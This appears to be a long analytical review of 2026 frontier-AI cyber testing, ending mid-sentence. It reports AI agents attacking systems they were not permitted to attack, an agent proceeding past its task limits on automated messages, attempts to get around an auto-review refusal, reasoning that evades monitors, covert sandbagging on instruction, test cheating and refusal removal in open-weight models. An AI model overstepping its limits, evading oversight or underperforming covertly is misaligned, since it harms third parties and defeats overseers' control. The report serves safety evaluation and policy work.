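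The test conditions also seem to have made the behaviour more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages to one another. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join in when they reasoned for longer. Testers use very hard tasks and large budgets to get close to a model's capability ceiling, and both appear to push models towards forbidden methods.

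Ordinary customers rarely ask an agent to exploit software, so the July events are not a forecast of normal use. But customers do give agents long tasks that turn out to be broken or impossible, and that part of the problem could easily carry over to normal use. Agents also behaved differently under the same test conditions, and some refused to take part after seeing what the others were doing.

The harm to Hugging Face came from testing, and mostly from a prototype with no planned release. A company that starts measuring risk to the public only when it launches a model will miss such cases. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says more generally that risks are now emerging "during AI development itself". Testing under unrestricted conditions is one way of using a model, and it combines the company's strongest systems with its weakest safeguards, so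 an estimate of the danger a model poses to outsiders should include the danger from testing.

### A test modelled on the break-in

OpenAI later built a test of this propensity by taking the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planting a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching that flag took substantial effort, comparable to solving one of the easier ExploitGym tasks.

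OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after the off-limits targets in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, its more capable successor, never did. Astra solved 1.3% of the assigned tasks legitimately, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

OpenAI warned that these figures describe behaviour in a test without cyber safeguards, "not normal production use". They are useful for comparing the two models, which had the same opportunity to attack, but the 56% figure is not the probability that a customer's agent will attack somebody.

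On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the test's limits. The test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult hacking challenges, so it provides little evidence about other tasks. A rate of zero also doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. OpenAI added that it had not trained Astra on traps built to resemble this test, although Astra's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

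A rate of zero is also more reassuring when it comes from more runs. After *n* independent runs without an attempt, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*. Three hundred such runs would still be compatible with a rate of 1%, which would mean 1,000 attempts if a developer ran 100,000 similar tasks.

Both models sometimes reasoned about being tested. Astra mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built. OpenAI points out that such reasoning can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it suspects it is being checked, or recklessly because it thinks its surroundings aren't real.

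AISI found the opposite ranking in a different test, which used other AI models to simulate a hard hacking evaluation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives an early result of 60 out of 499 runs (12%). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports a much higher share from the results AISI published in late September, perhaps because the two figures cover different sets of scenarios.

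The forbidden targets differed, which may explain the opposite rankings. OpenAI's were part of the test's infrastructure, while AISI's included outside software projects. Training against cheating may have taught Astra to leave test infrastructure alone, but not outside projects.

Astra also often suspected that AISI's scenario was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that the environment is simulated, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

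The clearest finding from AISI's test is that Astra's attack rate depended heavily on its instructions. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs, about one-thirtieth of the earlier rate. In the July incident, AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. A propensity measured under one set of instructions may therefore be a very poor guide to how a model will behave for customers who write different ones.

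### Whether production safeguards would have prevented the break-in

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It based this on tests it ran afterwards.

The most relevant of these tests measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). The technical report calls such experiments preliminary.

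Even a 100-fold reduction may leave a considerable risk when there are many runs. Suppose it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 56% to 0.56%, and agents then made one independent attempt at each of the 198 unsolved tasks. The chance that at least one of them would go after an off-limits target is

1 − (1 − 0.0056)¹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.67

This calculation is only an illustration, because the 56% comes from a test with a planted target and an attempt may fail. But in July the agents shared their discoveries, so one successful agent could have helped many others.

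Further layers of protection, such as OpenAI's auto-review system, would have lowered the risk more. Auto-review uses a second model to check risky commands before they run. In the retrospective tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. An attack of this kind takes many steps, so blocking a few of them might have stopped it. Auto-review isn't a complete barrier, though. In a separate test described in the system card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal from auto-review in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort.

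OpenAI also says its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker support for the claim, because it refers to the monitoring in use in late August, not in July, and OpenAI had used hindsight during its investigation to improve the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the run continue.

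The production classifiers would plausibly have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe, but this mostly means that the safeguards would have blocked the hacking test. It is weak evidence about whether an agent doing permitted work would stay within bounds.

*Path to Astra* makes a stronger claim than the technical report, which says only that the safeguards would have "detected" the incident as unsafe. The evidence fits the report's wording better. Production safeguards would probably have made the break-in much less likely, but OpenAI hasn't shown that they would have prevented it. The results are also more reassuring for people who use ChatGPT than for businesses that run the same models with their own software and instructions.

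### What testers changed, and the realism they lost

AISI used to give agents internet access by default in these tests, but now requires its teams to justify it. It has added monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and now checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI said it could resume most evaluation activity. Two months later, it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its paper on the Zero Energy tests.

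OpenAI barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly. It also now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or tests the model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After the AISI incident, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had called for real-time oversight, warning that detection after the fact would not be enough (quoted in Muncaster 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

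OpenAI reported on 26 August that some of its research was slowly resuming under the new controls, while other work still needed upgrades. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

Removing the internet makes a hacking test safer but less like a real attack. A criminal can download new tools, read about a flaw published yesterday, or write to an employee under a false name. An agent in a closed network can do these things only if testers provide substitutes, so its score may fall further below its capability ceiling. In July, AISI saw a model invent identities and pressure a maintainer, which was among the most worrying things it saw that month, and testers could not have observed this in a closed network with no simulated people.

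Scores from closed tests are more trustworthy in one respect, because a model can't go online to find the answers. Cheating is common, and AISI reported in July that it had found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Testers can recover some of the lost realism. When a task needs it, OpenAI lets high-risk tests use a cached internet service, which can supply reference material without giving the agent open internet access. AISI goes further by simulating people whom a model can try to deceive without harming anyone. But Astra's suspicions about those simulations show a weakness in this approach, since a model that recognises a simulated victim may treat a real one differently.

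## GPT-6 Astra: from test results to a restricted release

GPT-6 Astra was still in development when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August, less than four weeks after the break-in, that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI based this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments, and announced it the next day. On 1 September it said that Astra did meet the threshold, and on 3 September it released the model.

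No earlier OpenAI model had been rated above High. OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but it must have stronger safeguards during development and for public release. In August the company tightened security around Astra's weights, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused any internal use that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

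OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but restricted its most advanced hacking functions. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers (businesses that build on the model) were due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the advanced hacking functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend these to vetted defenders through an access level called Daybreak Blue.

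### The evidence for a Critical rating

A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity, without human help, in what OpenAI calls "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

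The best evidence on exploits comes from a test in which OpenAI's own experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They could monitor the test for safety and check the results, but OpenAI barred them from suggesting ideas or steering the search.

OpenAI reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and built an attack that escaped its sandbox after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

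GPT-5.5 had failed at a similar task in the spring, finding leads but never producing a complete exploit. Repeating Astra's test on the official browser also removes an objection that still applies to Anthropic's Firefox test of Mythos Preview, which left out some of the browser's protections.

Still, the condition requires "many" systems, and OpenAI has described complete attacks on only two. Astra found other zero-days in benchmark tests, which adds some support, but the published evidence falls short of the condition. OpenAI was probably right to apply the rating anyway, because releasing a dangerous model with weak protection would be worse than placing unnecessary restrictions on some customers.

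The evidence on whole attacks was weaker in September. Exploiting a browser is one step in an attack on a company, and the attacker still has to reach the right machine, move through the network and find something worth taking. The closest evidence came from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage operations in which Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. OpenAI's public explanation of the rating restates only the exploit condition, which is enough to justify it. But forecasting damage to real organisations also requires evidence about whole attacks, and the best of that evidence arrived three months after the release.

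### A perfect score and its replacement

Astra's most quotable result, 100% on ExploitBench, is some of the weaker evidence. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, along with the fix for each. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and its score reflects the best it managed in five attempts. If every flaw were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded in only 56% of attempts would have about even odds of a perfect score:

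(1 − 0.44⁵)⁴¹ ≈ 0.5

Astra may also have memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different old flaw that it recalled. OpenAI says such contamination may have inflated the score.

OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on this set and treats the drop from 100% as the main lesson. That drop probably exaggerates the effect of contamination, because OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution, whereas the old score also credits partial progress and keeps the best of five attempts. The newer flaws may also be harder. Astra found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks, which matters more for the Critical rating than the score does.

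Other tests suggest that the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is real. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out how a program behaves without seeing its source code. The 262 tasks come from 19 privately written programs, so they are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. With four tries per task, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many tokens. OpenAI also built 22 challenges, nearly all involving zero-days, from software similar to what it uses internally. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

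### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets a goal that testers can verify, such as reading data it shouldn't have access to, and nobody plants a flaw for it to find. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular also breaks the results down by how hard it had expected the challenges to be:

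| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are poor predictors of how these models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. So the zero in the last row is less reassuring than it looks. There are also only seven Elite challenges, and failing all seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to about a third.

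Irregular's setup was also easier than real-world conditions in one respect. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox that normally contains such code. An attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox in a browser with its usual protections.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts saw two on targets that OpenAI calls hardened. The companies may use "hardened" differently. A difference in effort could also explain the results, because OpenAI's browser test ran for 41 hours with web access and dozens of helpers, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. If so, Irregular's result understates Astra's maximum capability more than OpenAI's does.

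Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection in Irregular's tests, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51%. Avoiding detection was also what the accounts banned by Anthropic most often asked for help with. However, Irregular estimates that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra, assuming the same price per token.

### When the model exceeds its instructions

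OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model have to protect against attacks the model starts without being asked, as well as against malicious users. AISI tested for such unsanctioned attacks in its simulations, and Astra made far fewer of them when its instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

AISI's findings in OpenAI's system card also show how Astra came to make these attacks. In runs chosen as more likely to go wrong, Astra discussed the limits of its task in its written reasoning every time, but often went on to exceed them. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after identifying them as automated in its reasoning.

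Astra apparently detected that a limit might exist but proceeded when permission was unclear. That would explain why clearer instructions helped so much. This behavior is also worrying in a product, because customers often write vague instructions.

OpenAI relies partly on a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop its work. But Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's. When AISI told the models to control some feature of their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack.

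Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect from a model's actions. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol, but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it underperformed covertly.

The experiment shows that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance when told to, which weakens any claim that it falls short of a threshold. For example, OpenAI's rating of Astra below High for AI self-improvement relies on the model having performed as well as it could. The experiment isn't evidence that Astra underperformed in those tests. The Critical rating is unaffected, because a model can't fake an exploit that works.

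### Which version the numbers describe

Most of the alarming figures describe a version of Astra that ordinary customers don't get. When OpenAI published the ExploitBench results, it noted that they reflected Daybreak Blue access and not the default product. The difference between the two is enormous:

| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Configuration |
|---|---|
| 100% on ExploitBench | Daybreak Blue |
| 92% of requests for demonstration exploits completed | Daybreak Blue |
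| 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits completed | Default |
| 91.5% of jailbreak prompts refused | The model's own refusals, without the production filters |
| Every completed run of Zero Energy solved | Cyber safeguards disabled |

Defenders use demonstration exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. The permissive version completed about 38 times as many requests for these exploits as the default version did. It also completed 76.9% of simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their own security, compared with 7.4% for the default. Even Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test that included work outside the programme's purpose.

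The default version will therefore almost never give an exploit to someone who plainly asks for one, whatever Astra scored on ExploitBench. But the 2.4% doesn't estimate what a determined attacker would get, because these requests included no attempts to get around the safeguards.

Refusals can also make a capability test understate what a model can do. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign, but many of its failures were refusals. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a right answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, so whether Astra reaches the 80% threshold depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice.

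The deployed configuration also varies by customer. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version of Astra, which refuses more requests that could serve either attack or defence. The monitor for unauthorised actions can pause a conversation in ChatGPT, but it can't automatically pause some requests from business API customers. Because the monitor runs while the model works, OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. Someone who takes over a vetted defender's account may also get the permissive version. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it planned for, and one activist in Anthropic's records worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys.

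### What a 91.5% refusal rate leaves open

OpenAI measured Astra's resistance to misuse with a fixed set of hacking prompts that other AI systems had written to get past refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them (95% confidence interval 88–94%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (54–64%).

The comparison favours Astra because the attacking systems had learned to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in Astra's training. Astra is probably harder to fool than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap is a poor measure of how much harder.

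Neither rate shows what happens when someone keeps trying. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent. A real attacker's odds of success rise as they learn from each refusal, but repeated attempts also draw attention to the account, which lowers those odds. The test also left out the filters that check Astra's answers in the product, so someone who got past the refusals might still get no answer. Even if a prompt gets through, the answer may be too poor to be useful.

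Tests of the complete product are more relevant to deployed risk. Four private companies searched for jailbreaks with more visibility into the safeguards than ordinary users have, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious case. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways to get help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

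These results look better than those for GPT-5.5, whose safeguards AISI defeated in six hours. But criminals far outnumber testers and have more time than any testing period allows.

### Zero Energy

In work published on 1 December, AISI tested Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest range. AISI had built a series of tougher networks since April in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy represents a company whose designers had thought through likely attacks and reviewed the network's security. AISI did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one.

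GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, succeeded in 12 of 12 runs (95% confidence interval 74–100%). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs (72–100%), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included for comparison, never succeeded. All of these runs attacked the same company's network, so the results don't show how often the models would succeed against other companies.

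The often-quoted $50 is the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, so a typical run presumably cost more. Even at $500, a small criminal group could afford the attack.

Three features of the test made success easier than it would be in reality. The first is that nobody was defending the network, which matters particularly for Astra because its evasion skills had improved so little. At Hugging Face, a security team detected and stopped OpenAI's agents, but only after the agents had got in.

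The second feature was a setup error that gave the model access AISI hadn't intended, so the result doesn't cleanly show that the model could break in from the planned starting point. If the error helped all three models equally, it can't explain why both versions of Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The evidence for an improvement between models is therefore stronger than the evidence that Astra could have succeeded without the unintended access.

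AISI had also disabled the cyber safeguards, so the result isn't a success rate for customers of the public product.

The score is still a lower bound on what Astra can do. Astra won every run, so the score doesn't show how much harder a network it could have beaten. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The lack of defenders limits what the result implies about real companies, but the lower bound still applies to similar networks that nobody is monitoring.

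Zero Energy also provides much of the evidence about whole attacks that was missing in September. Astra chose its own route through a fairly secure company network and completed the attack without help. The network had no security team, so it's debatable whether it counts as a "hardened target", but it's much closer to one than the small, weakly defended network that Mythos Preview successfully attacked in April.

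### What has happened since the release

In the first two months, officials saw many software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not risen comparably so far. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being discovered (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

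Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Astra was released in September, but the agency blamed freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers could in principle be supplying access to Astra, though the NCSC did not name it.

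The timing is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a quiet period. Some of the attacks behind the November statement must have happened while officials were still reporting no general increase. The statements may differ partly because AI-assisted attacks can rise without a rise in attacks overall, but delays in discovering and reporting break-ins probably explain some of the difference too.

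The attacks didn't need Critical ability. None of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents it had seen. The attacking software worked fast and cheaply, but it was noisy enough to detect easily. OpenAI's exploit condition requires a model to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A model could fall well short of that and still help with most of the attacks the NCSC reported. So the threshold may be a good warning sign for rare, very serious attacks but of little use for predicting common ones.

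The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published it. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says that progress in frontier models has changed the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the practical advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

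Organisations would be wise to follow that advice even if Astra's safeguards hold perfectly, because many of the attackers the NCSC described in November were using open models.

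## Open-weight models: gpt-oss and Kimi K3

OpenAI can filter Astra's answers, close an account or withdraw the model because every request passes through its servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up those controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained in July 2026 that refusal training stays in the weights, but that users can often reverse it easily and nobody can recall the copies.

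Unrestricted testing is much closer to deployment for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model without safeguards from the day of release, while few customers can get a closed model in that form. The tests may even understate the capabilities of the versions people end up using, because users can keep training the model.

The developer also has fewer ways to argue that a release is safe. It can't rely on safeguards that users can remove, so it has to argue that the model is incapable of serious harm, or that equally capable models are already available. OpenAI used both arguments in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b.

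### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions the company asked before the release:

- Could attackers train the model further until it reached the High threshold in biology or hacking?
- Would the release significantly advance what open models could do in biology?

In biology, High means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

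*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without reducing its general ability. It then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

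The assumed attacker has machine-learning skills, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

Removing refusals mattered most on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the biology version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability. Further training helped less with finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On one such test, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

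The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open model.

Training gpt-oss to hack achieved very little. On professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, the hacking version's gain over the original was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 points below o3. No model completed any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. The original had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

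Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional task to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching source code offline, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training.

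### How close the model was to the threshold

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold, so a model that did no better than o3 should be below it too. This reasoning is convincing for hacking, because both models were far below the threshold.

In biology, o3 was much closer. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The assessment therefore depended heavily on the fourth, which tested finding mistakes in protocols.

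OpenAI hasn't published the scores that would count as High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders can't check whether the measured scores left enough of a safety margin.

The outside review was also narrow. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from all its outside reviewers.

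Active Site's laboratory trial that summer somewhat supports the decision in retrospect, because it suggests that models of that generation were unlikely to give novices a large benefit.

### Whether OpenAI can stand in for the strongest attacker

Few criminals can match OpenAI's training methods or hire its experts, so OpenAI's failure to reach the High threshold is good evidence about what most of them could have done in 2025, but weaker evidence about the strongest attackers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data, with no examples of real zero-days, and gave the model only simple tools. Their scores, like other capability scores, are lower bounds.

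The assumed attacker had a budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 per hour. The attacker mainly lacks the expertise to build such a model, and that expertise spreads to more people over time.

The study leaves out governments and rival AI companies that can build comparable models themselves. This is reasonable as long as they keep their improvements private, because gpt-oss would add little to what they already have. But METR describes a case the study doesn't cover, in which a biology start-up extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. A novice could then download a model that they lack the expertise to produce.

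Kimi K3 shows how much such retraining can add. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched K3 in July 2026 and published its weights soon after, as TechInformed confirms. In October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes this model as K3 with substantially more computing power used in its later training.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, and a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5%. A safety margin added to K3's score in July would have needed to be about 57 percentage points to cover the 90.5% that the same starting model could reach 14 weeks later.

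Moonshot made these improvements itself, but once the K3 weights were public, another company with comparable skills and computing power could have attempted similar ones.

OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking barely improved the model's hacking ability, perhaps because the training concentrated on hacking exercises when the model's main weaknesses were more general. Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task. If general training explains the difference between the two models' hacking ability, ordinary commercial development may raise an open model's hacking ability more than a deliberate attempt to make it dangerous.

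### A baseline that rises with each release

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same training or tools, so those models could probably have scored higher, and the real gap may be smaller than the one measured.

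It also left out how easy each model is to use. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so many more people can run it than can run a very large model with the same score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that people downloaded a later open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, less than 5% as often as gpt-oss in the first month after release.

OpenAI's conclusion also depended on the timing of its study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through the study, and OpenAI relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model might have looked like an advance.

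OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with that of o3, not with that of other open models. CAISI later tested gpt-oss on the Cybench hacking tasks, where it scored 49.5%, compared with 35.5% for the open model DeepSeek R1-0528. Gpt-oss may therefore have made open models more capable at hacking, though from a low starting point.

By May 2026, gpt-oss had become part of the baseline for assessing new open-weight models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new open-weight coding model with gpt-oss-120b and two other models, and concludes that releasing the new model is unlikely to increase risk meaningfully.

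Wallace and colleagues warn that small advances can add up over a series of open releases and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Moonshot used similar reasoning when it removed the hacking material, saying it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. On its chosen test, the uncut version scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7%, and the released version scored lower. Yet AISI later found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach its level on simulated networks, so a model can trail its rivals on the developer's test and still be an advance on another.

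Comparing a release with existing models is a sensible way to decide whether withholding it would achieve anything, but it can't show that the existing models are safe. Developers also need a limit that doesn't rise when a competitor publishes a stronger model.

### Testing without fine-tuning

Some developers still release open models without testing what further training could do. Meta states that it did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It intends to explore such tests.

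That assumption is weak because a malicious user doesn't need to do the training. Other people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, and anyone can download them.

Even without fine-tuning, results for the same model can vary widely. In Meta's tests, which counted a Cybench task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, gpt-oss-120b solved 27.5% of the tasks. This is 22 points below CAISI's figure for gpt-oss, a difference more than twice the gap between the best and worst models in Meta's comparison. The two testers may have used different settings or tasks. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described how to solve a task without attempting it, which may have lowered its score.

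### Kimi K3: far behind the frontier, or five months behind

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public and published their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

K3 did much worse than the leading American models on cyberattack tests. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. K3 did not achieve full code execution, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in an average of 20. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models.

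But UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The relevant comparison for deployed risk is therefore between K3, a weaker model that attempts the attacks, and stronger American models that will usually refuse.

K3 was also a clear advance among open models. The previous best, GLM-5.2, had scored 24% on ExploitBench and averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones. K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts. The institutes took this as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own after someone has given it access.

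Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in AISI's April tests. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so on this measure K3 was about five months behind it.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar delay. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of Irregular's multi-stage CyScenarioBench scenarios. Closed models began solving them in early 2026, and K3 was the first open-weight model that Irregular saw succeed. K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, the harder set based on real products.

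### Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, when it represented the best of the closed models. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the number of complete runs:

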